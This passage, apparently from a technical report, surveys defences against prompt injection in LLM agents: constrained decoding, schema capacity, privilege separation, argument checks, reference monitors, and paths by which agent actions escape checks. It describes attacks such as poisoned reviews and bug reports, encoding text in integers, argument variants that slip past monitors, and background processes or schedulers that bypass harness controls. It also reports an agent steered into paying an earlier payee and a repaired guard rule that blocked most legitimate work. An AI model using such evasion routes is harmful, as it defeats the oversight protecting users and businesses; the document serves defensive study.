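Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token it knows, and the software that runs the model picks one. In *constrained decoding*, that software blocks every token that would break the schema. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested two programs that do this, Outlines and XGrammar. Outlines works roughly as follows:

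1. Before the model writes anything, the program compiles the schema into a finite-state machine. Each state records how far the output has got and which characters may come next.
2. At each step, the program finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid output and sets the probability of all others to zero. This is called *masking*.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
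4. It picks a token using the new probabilities, moves to the next state and repeats until the output is complete.

XGrammar uses a compiled grammar instead and has less overhead. It took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a schema in Chavan's tests, while Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds on average, depending on the model.

Suppose the refund schema allows three values for the return status: "returned", "in transit" and "not returned". The extractor has just written the opening quotation mark and has five candidates for the next token.

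| Next token | Model's probability | After masking | After dividing by 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| returned | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| not | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| in | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| probably | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| I | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

If the program picks "returned", only a closing quotation mark can follow. The slot then holds a valid value, even if the customer still has the lamp. If an injection raised the model's probability of "returned" to 0.99, the program would go through the same four steps without detecting a problem.

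Masking can also change how likely valid answers are relative to each other. Suppose a model answers "returned" 30% of the time, starts with "in" 10% of the time and starts with "not" 20% of the time. "In" always leads to "transit", while "not" leads to "sure" 90% of the time and "returned" 10% of the time. Without constraints, the model writes "not returned" 2% of the time, which is about 5% of its valid answers. With constraints, the program blocks "sure", so every "not" becomes "not returned" and the share rises to 33%. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found such distortion in simple forms of constrained decoding.

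Here the distortion favours refusing the refund, but different wording could make it favour paying. A fourth value, "unclear", would give the model a valid output for doubtful cases, and the shop's code could then refuse or ask the customer.

### Valid output and correct values

An output is *valid* if it conforms to the schema and *correct* if it also contains the right values. Constrained decoding guarantees validity as long as the model finishes before it reaches its length limit.

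Chavan tested five small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or writing a tool call. Without constraints, each model produced 11 to 14 valid outputs. With constraints, all the outputs were valid, and some also became correct. For example, two models had written receipt prices as text where the schema required numbers, and the constraint eliminated this error.

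Other errors remained. One task required a web search and an email, but the smallest model called only the search tool, with or without constraints, because the schema accepted a single call. Another model made both calls and got full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Constrained decoding has nothing to repair if a model already writes valid tool calls. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports results for Llama and Mistral models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which compares each call's function and arguments with the expected ones. These models produced valid calls every time without constrained decoding, and adding it changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points.

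Singh and colleagues found a wide gap between validity and correctness in stronger models too. They gave 21 models a schema to fill in from Wikipedia passages, meeting transcripts and text from scanned documents. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score and followed the schema 99.3% of the time. It got 79.8% of the values right, but only 46.9% of its responses had every value right. The scoring was strict. For example, "United States" counted as wrong if the reference answer was "American", but a guardrail that compares exact strings would be equally strict. The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, and newer models may do better.

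Enforcing a schema can also replace obvious failures with wrong values. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested how well models extract fields from 995 emails about topics such as sick leave and equipment loans. It compared only including the schema in the prompt with also having the software running the model enforce it.

| Count across all models | Schema in prompt only | Schema in prompt and enforced |
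|---|---|---|
| Fully correct outputs | 7,791 | 7,646 |
| Failed outputs | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |

Some of the additional wrong values come from outputs that would otherwise have failed and had no values to count. They can't all come from there, because one model with 14 billion parameters had almost no failures to begin with and still dropped from 433 fully correct outputs to 364. Replacing failed outputs with wrong values is bad for a guardrail that fails closed, because it can stop a failed output but not a wrong value of the right type.

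### When structured modes make extraction worse

Providers offer constrained decoding as a *structured output* mode, which does not always produce more valid outputs. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 35 PDF documents, first with the schema in the prompt and then with each provider's structured mode. A field passed if its value was close enough to the reference answer, and every field in an invalid output failed.

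| Measure | Schema in prompt | Structured mode |
|---|---|---|
| Valid outputs, all models | 107 of 210 | 77 of 210 |
| Valid outputs for résumés | 26 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Fields passed, best model overall | 6.9% | 5.5% |
| Fields passed, GPT-5 on credit agreements | 86.9% | 70.0% |
| Fields passed, GPT-5.2 on research papers | 6.2% | 51.0% |

Validity fell mostly because each provider supports only part of the schema language. All three rejected the résumé schema outright, which accounts for 26 of the net loss of 30 valid outputs. The overall pass rates are low mainly because one financial schema with 369 fields supplied 84% of all the fields, and no model produced a valid output for it.

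GPT-5's drop on credit agreements is harder to explain, since that schema had only 13 fields. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that following the grammar may compete with the model's attention to the document, but did not test this. GPT-5.2 gained a lot on research papers, so the effect can go either way, and a developer would have to measure it for their own model and schema.

Their results for sports documents also show a large gap between validity and correctness. With the schema in the prompt, 27 of 30 outputs were valid, but only 12.5% of fields passed. The scoring overstated this gap, because a list of athletes could fail for its structure even when most of its values were right.

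### Schemas enforced only by the prompt

Many developers put the schema in the prompt, check the reply in code and ask again if the reply fails. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, studied 3,997 such attempts by nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. The check rejected 28.2% of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failures, and the other eight models failed 9.3% of the time.

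The most common fault was that the model put its JSON inside the marks that chat programs use to display code. Verma removed the marks from all 681 of these replies, but only 48.0% then passed. Most of the others exceeded a length limit, a fault that the original error message didn't show. Code that strips the marks therefore has to check the contents again.

One failure that Verma reports shows a danger of forcing a value to fit a pattern. The schema required identifiers to start with a lower-case letter, and the thing to identify was a street address, 888 7th Avenue. A model returned "888_7th_avenue", which was faithful to the source but invalid. Verma did not test constrained decoding or measure whether the values were correct, but constrained decoding would have blocked the leading digit and forced the model to start the identifier differently. Similarly, if a shop gave its order-number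 slot the wrong pattern, the decoder could turn a real order number into one that belongs to somebody else.

The schema also doesn't cover some requirements a developer may have, such as two fields agreeing with each other. Verma notes that custom checks of this kind have to run in code after the model has finished.

None of these studies included an attacker. When Yu and colleagues added one, as described earlier, most outputs were valid JSON containing the attacker's argument.

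### How much a slot can carry

A grammar limits how much of an attacker's message can get through a slot. If a slot accepts k values, it holds one of those k values whatever the email contains. So it can carry at most log₂ k *bits*, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) derives a similar limit from information theory. A language model's output is random and hard to analyse, but a deterministic program placed after the model can map every output to a fixed set of results. If D is the set of permitted messages, the program passes on at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits per message, where the extra 1 counts one outcome outside D, such as a rejection.

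| Slot | Permitted values | Maximum capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 2 | 1 bit |
| Enumeration with three values | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Whole number from 0 to 365 | 366 | 8.5 bits |
| Four-digit order number | 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
| Identifier in Verma's schema, 3 to 31 characters | about 3 × 10⁴⁸ | 161 bits |
| Free text, 200 keyboard characters | 95²⁰⁰ | 1,314 bits |

Verma's identifier pattern allows only lower-case letters, digits and underscores, but an attacker can still fit a short English sentence into its 31 characters by using underscores in place of spaces. A fixed number of digits is a much safer pattern for a slot that another model will read.

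Capacities add up across a schema. Suppose the refund schema accepts an amount from 0 to 200 whole dollars, an age from 0 to 365 days and a boolean for the return:

201 × 366 × 2 = 147,132 combinations

log₂ 147,132 ≈ 17.2 bits

That is roughly two characters of ordinary text, too little for any written instruction. If the developer adds a 200-character free-text slot for the customer's reason, the capacity rises to about 1,331 bits, enough for a sentence or two. These limits apply per message, so an attacker who sends 50 emails gets 50 times the capacity.

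### Why the count does not limit the harm

The capacity of a schema depends on how many values it permits, while the possible damage depends on what those values do. Let S be the set of slot values that the schema permits, P the policy and L(s) the shop's loss if the extractor outputs s. Then:

capacity = log₂ |S|

worst loss = the largest L(s) for any s in S that satisfies P

Of the 147,132 combinations in the refund schema, 6,231 satisfy the policy (201 amounts × 31 ages × 1 return status), and an attacker needs only one of them. If a customer bought a $180 item 12 days ago and kept it, only the return status blocks the refund, so a single false boolean, which carries one bit, releases $180. A slot with 1,000 product categories carries ten bits, but a false value there releases no money if the shop uses the slot only for its sales statistics.

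*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) builds capacity into a security policy. Its system, FIDES, ranks booleans below enumerations and enumerations below strings, and records each value's type alongside a label for its origin. A policy can then let a boolean drawn from untrusted text influence an important action, because the text's influence is limited to one bit. This is reasonable if both values lead to acceptable actions. It would be a mistake for the refund assistant, where that bit decides whether the shop pays.

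A grammar can limit the harm if every value it permits is acceptable. An order slot limited to the logged-in customer's own orders, like the menu described earlier, meets this condition as long as code looks up the other facts. It would be as safe with 300 orders as with three, although its capacity would rise from 1.6 bits to 8.2.

A slot's capacity matters more when another language model reads the slot, because that model might follow an instruction written there. Code that only compares two numbers, such as 12 and 30, will not follow an instruction however long the slot is.

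### Keeping untrusted text away from the model with tools

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two models. The *privileged* model takes the user's requests and can use tools. The *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary code, called the *controller*, moves data between them.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model requests the email from the controller, which fetches it and stores it in a variable, $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display $VAR2 to the user.

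The privileged model sees only the names of the variables. An instruction in the email might corrupt the summary, but it never reaches a model that can act on it. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only has to sort text into fixed categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the privileged model.

Willison calls the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection. The user also reads the summary, so an attacker could use it to persuade the user to do something harmful, such as pasting private data into a website.

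Variables do not protect the tools that receive their contents, either. In Girrens and Wang's invoice example, the privileged model could order a payment to an attacker's account without seeing the account number stored in $VAR1.

The pattern also restricts what the assistant can do, because a model cannot plan with information it never receives. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to complete today's tasks from a to-do list, and the agent has to read the tasks before it can choose its tools. FIDES lets the privileged model query a quarantined model and specify a schema for the answer, which constrained decoding enforces.

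### Type-directed privilege separation

*Type-directed privilege separation* turns Willison's exception into a general design. The quarantined agent converts untrusted text into a structured message, called a *handoff*, which the privileged agent reads instead of the text. The handoff can contain numbers, booleans and enumerations, as well as lists and objects built from them. Free text has to stay in an *opaque variable*, which the privileged agent can insert into a result but cannot read. The design's creators tested it on three agents.

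**The shopping agent** looks for a product that meets a user's request and reads customer reviews before buying. The attack uses a malicious review to steer the agent away from the right product. In the protected version, the quarantined agent scores each review on how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged agent sees the median of each score, the number of reviews, and the rest of the product page.

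**The calendar agent** arranges a meeting by exchanging emails with another person. It can read the user's calendar, and the attacker tries to make it reveal the entries. In the protected version, the quarantined agent turns the emails into a list of suggested times, each chosen from a fixed set of slots. It puts the meeting description in an opaque variable. The privileged agent compares the times with the calendar, and a separate model, which never sees the other person's emails, writes the reply.

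**The bug-fixing agent** reads a bug report and repairs the software. Anyone can add text to a public bug report, so an attacker adds a request for an unrelated file. The protected version has four parts:

- The quarantined agent reads the report and chooses one of 52 bug types and one of three sizes of repair. It also lists suspicious places in the code, giving a file number, a first and last line and one of eight roles for each.
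- A planner reads this handoff and a clean copy of the code, and writes three possible plans in ordinary language.
- A judge, which has access to the bug report, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
- The privileged agent carries out that plan on another clean copy.

The planner can safely write in ordinary language because it never receives the bug report. The judge does receive it, but the most harm it can do is pick the worst of three plans.

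The researchers tested each agent with and without the protection, using GPT-4o for shopping and the calendar and GPT-5.2 for bugs.

| Agent | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

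The protection did not measurably hurt the first two agents' performance. They handled three more of 500 shopping requests and one more of 100 meetings, which could easily be chance. The bug-fixing agent's successful repairs fell by about a third, from 123 out of 180 to 81. The researchers attribute this to the importance of ordinary language in bug reports, which often describe how the software should behave. A list of line numbers leaves that out.

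A task therefore suffers less when a few typed values can express what matters in the text. For example, a meeting time fits into an enumeration with nothing lost. Finding a good handoff can also take work. The researchers needed considerable testing on a separate set of bugs before they settled on theirs.

The design guaranteed the zeros for the attacks tested, because the privileged agents never received the injected text. Each attack was also a single fixed text with a narrow definition of success. The researchers counted a bug-fixing attack as successful only if the extra file appeared in the finished repair, and a calendar attack only if an email contained a phrase they had hidden in the calendar's entries. They acknowledge that the design does not prevent deception. An attacker could write a bug report that points the agent to the wrong part of the code, and the handoff would then be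 a well-formed list of the wrong lines.

### Can an integer carry a command?

The case for the design rests on the claim that values of these types cannot contain a prompt injection. This holds for a score from 0 to 10, but an integer without an upper limit can encode a text of any length. In the standard computer codes for characters, H is 72 and I is 73, so a program could store the word "HI" as one number:

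72 × 256 + 73 = 18,505

The number is a message only if the recipient decodes it. A program that expects a line number will look for line 18,505 and find nothing. A language model might in principle recognise the encoded text, although nothing in its task would prompt it to. The researchers' tests do not include such an attack. The danger seems remote, but restricting the slot to a number does not by itself rule it out.

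Lists raise the same problem even if each number has a limit. In a project with 1,024 files of 1,024 lines each, one suspicious place in the bug-fixing agent's handoff carries up to 10 bits for the file, 3 for the role and 10 for each of the two line numbers, or 33 bits in total. Ten places carry up to 330 bits, enough for 41 characters of text. The quarantined agent decides how long the list is, so the whole handoff has no fixed capacity.

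A developer can close most of this gap by capping the length of the list and rejecting any line number that does not exist in the file. The handoff would then have a known maximum capacity, but an attacker could still choose which of the file's lines go on the list.

### The median of five reviews

The shopping agent's use of a median limits the effect of false values as well as their content. The median is the middle value when the scores are in order, so one extreme score has little effect on it. Suppose a product has five reviews, and the quarantined agent scores their support for it as 6, 7, 8, 9 and 9 out of 10. An attacker who wants the product to score badly takes control of some of the reviews, starting with the most favourable, and makes their scores 0.

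| Reviews the attacker controls | Scores in order | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 9 | 8 |
| 1 | 0, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 6, 7, 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 6, 7 | 0 |

The median of five scores stays within the range of the genuine ones if an attacker falsifies one or two, but an attacker who falsifies three can set it to any value. In general, the median of an odd number of scores stays within that range as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of them. An average would be weaker, because replacing a single 9 with a 0 would lower it from 7.8 to 6.

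This protection also requires the quarantined agent to score each review separately. If one model call read all five reviews, a single injection could change all five scores. In the shopping test, the researchers put the injection into one randomly chosen review per product, which a median handles well when there are at least three reviews.

An attacker may not need an injection. Someone who can post reviews freely could write six hostile ones, which the quarantined agent would correctly score as 0. With the five honest scores, these would bring the median to 0. To discount the hostile reviews, the shop would have to know which reviewers had bought the product, and that information is in its sales records, not in the reviews.

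## How well do coded checks on the extracted values hold up?

Code can also test each extracted value before a tool uses it. Carefully written checks work well against recognisably wrong values, such as an address outside the company or a file in the wrong folder. They can't stop a false value that the rules permit or an action that never goes through them.

### The steps of a sound check

Suppose the refund assistant emails one of the shop's two depots to say that a parcel is coming. The extractor takes the depot's address from the customer's message and returns "Returns@North.Example". A sound check then has four steps:

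1. *Parse the value into a typed object.* The code splits the text into a mailbox and a domain. It rejects the value if anything is left over, such as a second address.
2. *Canonicalise it.* The code converts both parts to lower case, so that each address has only one spelling. This is safe if the depots' mail server ignores case.
3. *Compare it with a list of permitted values.* The code accepts the address only if it exactly matches one of the two depots.
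4. *Pass that same object to the tool.* The mail tool receives the address that passed the check, never the original text.

A check can miss a dangerous value if it runs before the value is converted to its canonical form. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a program that makes this mistake with a file path. The program should open files only in one folder, so it tests whether the path begins with "/safe_dir/". The path "/safe_dir/../" passes, but ".." refers to the folder above, so the canonical path is "/", the top of the file system. The corrected code works out the canonical path first, then tests and returns it. MITRE also warns against decoding the same input twice, because the second decoding can produce a dangerous value after the check.

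A list of forbidden values is weaker than a list of permitted ones because the programmer has to foresee every spelling of a forbidden value. In a faulty example from OpenSSF's *Use Allow Lists Over Deny Lists*, a program rejects three forbidden web-page tags. A forbidden tag with an unexpected character inserted matches none of them, and a later conversion deletes the character and restores the tag. OpenSSF's corrected version accepts only permitted characters, so it rejects the altered tag even if the program doesn't first convert the input to a standard form. An unforeseen spelling gets past a forbidden list unnoticed, whereas exact matching against permitted values usually leads to a wrong refusal, which a customer can report.

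The fourth step prevents a parser differential between the check and the tool, but it doesn't cover everything that can change between the two. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025) describes a program that canonicalises a path, approves it and then opens the file. After the check, an attacker with some access to the file system can replace part of the path with a link to another place. The programming language Go therefore added the os.Root type, which opens files inside one chosen folder and, as part of opening them, refuses any path that leads out of it. This closes the gap on most systems, but Neil notes that it remains when Go runs through Node.js, which lacks the necessary file operations.

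A value that exactly matches a permitted one can still be wrong, since the customer could name the wrong depot. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports a similar problem in a simulated bank, where coded rules let an agent pay only people named by the user or found in the account's history. In 288 attacks, no money went to the attacker's account. In eight of them, however, the agent responded to the attacker's payment request by paying an earlier payee instead, and the rules allowed it.

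### Four monitors and 33 attack variants

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) examines how much careful checking adds by comparing four reference monitors in a test environment with 13 tasks and 12 tools. Five of the tools read material such as emails, files and web pages, where the injected text appears. The other seven can send an email, post data to a website, write or delete a file, change a configuration, run a command or set a control value on industrial equipment.

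A separate program, the *oracle*, checked whether each executed action went beyond what the user's request authorised. It canonicalised the arguments itself and did not use the monitors' verdicts. The researchers then varied the arguments of each attack, for example by adding a recipient, writing a number as text or using a path that leads out of its folder. This produced 33 variants that would have worked without a monitor.

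| Monitor | What it checks | Variants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Whether the agent may use the tool | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Naive argument checks | The arguments too, without protection against such tricks | 18 of 33 (55%) |
| Hardened argument checks | The arguments too, with protection against such tricks | 6 of 33 (18%) |
| Task-bound permissions | Whether this task needs this exact action, with a rule against sending out confidential data | 1 of 33 (3%) |

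These counts come from running the monitors' code, with no language model involved. Better-written argument checks reduced the number of admitted variants from 18 to six. The number then fell to one under a stricter policy that tied permissions to the user's request. A shop could make a similar change by replacing "the assistant may email any depot" with "this task may email the depot assigned to order 5512".

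### What two real models got through

Aljumaily and colleagues also ran the tasks with two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 156 attack episodes per defence on each model. The table shows how often the model proposed the attacker's action and how often the attack then succeeded.

| Monitor | 1.5B: proposed | 1.5B: succeeded | 7B: proposed | 7B: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
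| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Tool list | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Naive argument checks | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Task-bound permissions | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |

The models were about as easy to deceive with the monitors as without them, but the strictest monitor stopped nearly all the resulting actions. In 78 episodes without an attack, the larger model completed 99% of tasks with or without this monitor. The smaller model's completion rate rose from 50% to 71% because the monitor blocked unauthorised actions that the model had proposed by mistake.

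The naive and hardened checks performed almost identically here, although they had differed by a factor of three on the 33 variants. The attacks on the real models used fixed texts, and the models didn't vary how they wrote an argument. A company that tested its guardrail only with a fixed set of injections could therefore miss serious flaws in its argument checks.

Defences inside the model's prompt gave less consistent results. With an added warning, the smaller model proposed the attacker's action at almost the same rate as before, 65%, but the larger model's rate fell to 55%. Marking untrusted text and having the same model screen it for attacks lowered the rates to 12% for the smaller model and 0% for the larger one. For the larger model, that combination did better than the strictest monitor, although nobody tried to design an attack to get past the screening.

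### The false report

All the attacks that got past the strictest monitor, two with the smaller model and 12 with the larger, came from one task. The user wanted a report on the pressure in a piece of equipment, and the injected text made the agent put a false statement in it. In simplified form, the call might be:

```
write_file(file = "pressure-report", content = "Pressure is normal")
```

The checks admit a false report that the pressure is normal because the user asked for a report, which permits the tool, the file is the right one, and the content is ordinary text, as it should be. If the pressure really were normal, the correct call would be identical, so a stricter check would either admit both reports or block both.

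The code would need the pressure itself to distinguish the two. A developer could add a numeric field to the report and have code fill it from the sensor, just as the refund code can read a return status from the shop's records. This is harder for free text, for which Aljumaily and colleagues suggest human review.

The success rates of 1.3% and 7.7% depend heavily on the mix of tasks. If the 156 episodes were spread evenly over the 13 tasks, each task would have 12. The larger model's false report would then have got through in all 12 episodes of its task, and one task in 13 is 7.7%. The refund assistant's decisions about return status all resemble the pressure report, so an average over 13 varied tasks is a poor guide to the risk for an assistant like that.

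The researchers list several other limits. They wrote the tasks themselves and tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters. The strictest monitor's permissions match the oracle's list of authorised actions, so its near-zero rate on the actions it covers is partly a result of that match. The oracle also counted a report as falsified only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase, so it missed paraphrases. In 13% of the smaller model's attack episodes, the output was empty or unreadable, which may have hidden further attacks.

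### Simulated attackers and reviewers

Aljumaily and colleagues didn't test the real models against an attacker who adapted, or with human approval or taint tracking. For these, they ran the monitors' real code with a simulated model, so every figure in this table comes from simulation. An *adaptive* attacker had up to 25 attempts, with three versions of the arguments in each, and remembered which ones the monitor had blocked. In a harsher test, a *compromised* model always obeyed the attacker and tried every attack available. "Severe" actions included changing a configuration or an equipment setting.

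| Defence | Adaptive attacker succeeds | Compromised model succeeds | Compromised model takes a severe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Marked text and screening by a model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tool list | 85% | 92% | 62% |
| Naive argument checks | 85% | 92% | 62% |
| Hardened argument checks | 31% | 62% | 8% |
| Task-bound permissions | 8% | 23% | 0% |
| Task-bound permissions, human review and taint tracking | 3% | 9% | 0% |
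| Human review and taint tracking only | 64% | 100% | 100% |

The difference between naive and hardened checks reappears when the attacker varies the arguments. The compromised-model figures for the four monitors cover only these 13 tasks, but they are the most dependable part of the table because they don't depend on an estimate of how often a model obeys the attacker.

The adaptive figure for screening by a model is much weaker evidence. The simulation assumed that a model obeys more often as attacks get stronger and that prompt-based defences weaken with each attempt. When the researchers tried six supposedly increasing attack strengths on Qwen2.5-1.5B, it obeyed 4%, 21%, 50%, 4%, 0% and 4% of the time, so they rejected the assumed relationship between strength and obedience. The larger model's 0% with screening also does not support the simulated 100%, although that 0% came from fixed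 attacks.

In the simulation of human approval, each tool had a severity score from 3, for writing a file, to 9, for changing a configuration or an equipment setting. Sending confidential data out scored 10. Requiring approval only for calls that scored 8 or more did not improve on the strictest monitor, which had already blocked all the unauthorised calls in that range. Taint tracking helped because, once the agent had read untrusted text, a person also reviewed permitted actions with scores as low as 3 and could catch some of the false reports. This required 0.57 approval requests per legitimate task.

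The simulated reviewer caught an unauthorised call with probability

h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93^k

where L is the average number of approval requests per legitimate task, which represents fatigue, and k is the number of earlier attempts and requests in the same attack. With L = 0.6, the reviewer catches 74% of bad calls at first and only 36% after ten earlier requests. This is why review without a monitor failed completely against a compromised model, which could keep asking. Limiting each episode to one request reduced severe actions from 100% to 17%. The formula is an assumption about people, not a measurement, but a limit on requests makes sense for any reviewer who sometimes misses a bad one, since repeated attempts favour the attacker.

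Taint tracking could fail in the simulation too. When it marked nothing, the combined defence was only as good as the task-bound monitor alone. The researchers marked whole sessions as tainted, so they didn't test the harder job of tracking taint through the individual values a model produces.

### Actions that never reach the check

A monitor can only check the actions that pass through it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and compared them with eight system designs. The designs range from no control to a control in the operating system's kernel, the core program that manages files, processes and network connections.

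By their analysis, a gateway that handles tool calls sent over the web checks just one of the 15 paths. The permission system inside the *harness*, the program that runs the model and its tools, checks five. Five paths escape every design outside the kernel, even in combination:

- a tool reads or writes files, or opens a connection, directly from inside the harness;
- the agent's code contacts another program on the same machine, which acts for it;
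- the agent hands a job to a scheduler, which runs it later;
- a process continues in the background after the call that started it has ended;
- a tool server sends a request back to the harness.

Toyoda and colleagues then ran 15 actions through working systems and used a kernel sensor to record what happened. Harness permissions and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions took effect without any policy check. They included writing files, starting processes, opening network connections and accessing credentials.

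A kernel control can in principle observe 13 of the 15 paths, but it observes operations such as opening a file, not the tool's name or the agent's session, so it could not distinguish a $180 refund from a $20 one sent over the same connection. The tested kernel control checked only seven of the 15 actions and missed all seven tool calls.

The researchers replayed 15 fixed actions with no language model involved, and these covered only four of the 15 paths. The results for the other 11 paths come from analysis of the designs. In the results, "checked" means that a control evaluated the action, whether or not it made the right decision.

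A coding agent that can run commands has many of these paths available. A refund assistant needs far fewer, and the shop can protect the important one by keeping the payment system's password in the guarded payment tool. If the assistant then opens its own connection, it can't authorise a payment.

### Rules missing from compiled guards

Sometimes the action reaches the check but the relevant rule is missing. In another of Aljumaily and colleagues' simulations, each of the strictest monitor's rules had a 20% chance of being missing. The average harm from a compromised model rose from 0.69 to 1.62 on their ten-point scale.

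Missing rules are a particular risk when a model writes the checks. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from IBM Research that turns a policy document into guard code. A model finds the passages that apply to each tool and writes examples of requests that follow or break them. A model then turns the examples into tests and writes a guard for the tool, revising it until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts. The guard runs before every call to its tool.

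On an airline's policy, the best-scoring model for the first step, GPT-4o, found 77% of the relevant passages, and 88% of the passages it selected were correct. Adding an unrelated retail policy to the document reduced GPT-4o's combined score for completeness and accuracy from 0.80 to 0.65. The tests in the second step come from the passages the model found, so they can't reveal a passage it missed. The researchers point out that it is easier for an expert to remove a wrong passage than to notice a missing one.

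On 61 handwritten tests, guards based on a human-made list of passages passed 82% on average, and guards based on the automatic list passed 75%. Some failures were in the safe direction, since faulty code could stop a guard from finishing and so block a permitted action. With the guards, the agent's success rate still rose from 45.0% to 68.5% on 22 tasks in which a customer asked for something the policy forbids. The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may miss less.

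Yu, Kim and Choi looked for faults in the rules themselves. Their system, NOMOS, has a model propose rules several times and then checks them with ordinary code. Structural faults affected 37% of the 79 proposals for an airline and 13% of the 53 for a retailer. One proposed rule required customers to log in before the agent used any tool, including the tools for logging in. After some rules were repaired or rejected and duplicates were merged, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained. The share of record-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer.

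A rule can also be present and never take effect. In NOMOS, a rule that requires a fact blocks the action when the fact is missing, but a rule that forbids an action under some condition allows it when the code can't establish the condition. In a test based on workplace chat, one prohibition never applied to some of the tools it guarded because it checked for an argument called "recipient" that those tools did not have. Repairing the rule reduced the number of attacks that led to an executed call from 15 of 105 to none. But the repaired rule was broader and also blocked much legitimate work, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

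Yu, Kim and Choi run rules on records of past conversations to find those that block too much. In a telecom test, this exposed a rule that reversed the policy's meaning and refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful conversations. The method counts wrong refusals, so it would not expose a missing rule.

Some rules depend on what the customer said earlier. Zwerdling and colleagues list the conversation among a guard's inputs, but according to *PolicyGuard* (2026), the guards Zwerdling's system generates have no access to it and can't check rules about procedure, such as asking for confirmation. Sankar and colleagues wrote their 45 LeanGuard rules only for the parts of the τ²-Bench policies that code can enforce at the tool call. The agent still has to follow the rest itself, and it can give in to a persistent customer. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues simulated customers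 who changed their story in response to an agent's replies. Two existing defences reduced the agents' failures by only 8.4% to 9.4% on average.

Giving a guard the conversation brings back the extraction problem, because code can't interpret prose. *VeriGuard* (2025) formally verifies its policy code before use, but in the experiments a language model filled in the code's run-time arguments from the agent's data. Like LeanGuard's proof, the verification doesn't cover how the code gets its inputs.

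## Can a second model or a verifier catch a corrupted extraction?

A false return status can pass every check on its form, so a developer may want an independent check of the value itself. The simplest way is to run two extractors on the same email and compare their values. If the values differ, the shop refuses the refund or passes the request to staff.

Let A be the event that an attacker's email fools the first extractor, and B the event that it fools the second. Then:

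Pr[A and B] = Pr[A] × Pr[B given A]

Suppose each of two extractors is fooled by 10% of attack emails. If their failures are independent, Pr[B given A] is also 10%, and both fail on 1% of the emails. If every email that fools the first also fools the second, both fail on 10%, and the second adds no protection.

Comparing the values that two models extract works better against accidents than against attacks. Two models that misread a number by accident may well produce different wrong numbers, which exposes the error. But an injection can specify the value to extract, so two models that follow it will agree. The comparison also delays some honest customers. If each model misreads 1% of ordinary emails, and they rarely misread the same ones, the shop holds up almost 2% of ordinary emails.

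### How often one text fools two models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) measured Pr[B given A] for injections that redirect agents. It replayed successful attacks from a public competition on other models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest, worked on Opus 4.5.

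*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same asymmetry. Injections that hijacked a task on GPT-5 also hijacked that task on another model 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that worked on the less robust DeepSeek-R1.

Suppose attacks fool a strong extractor 10% of the time and a weak one 40% of the time. If their failures were independent, an attack would fool both 4% of the time. But if 82.5% of the attacks that fool the strong extractor also fool the weak one, both fail 8.25% of the time, which is only slightly better than the strong extractor's 10%. A team with only the weak extractor would gain a lot by adding the strong one, but nearly as much by switching to it.

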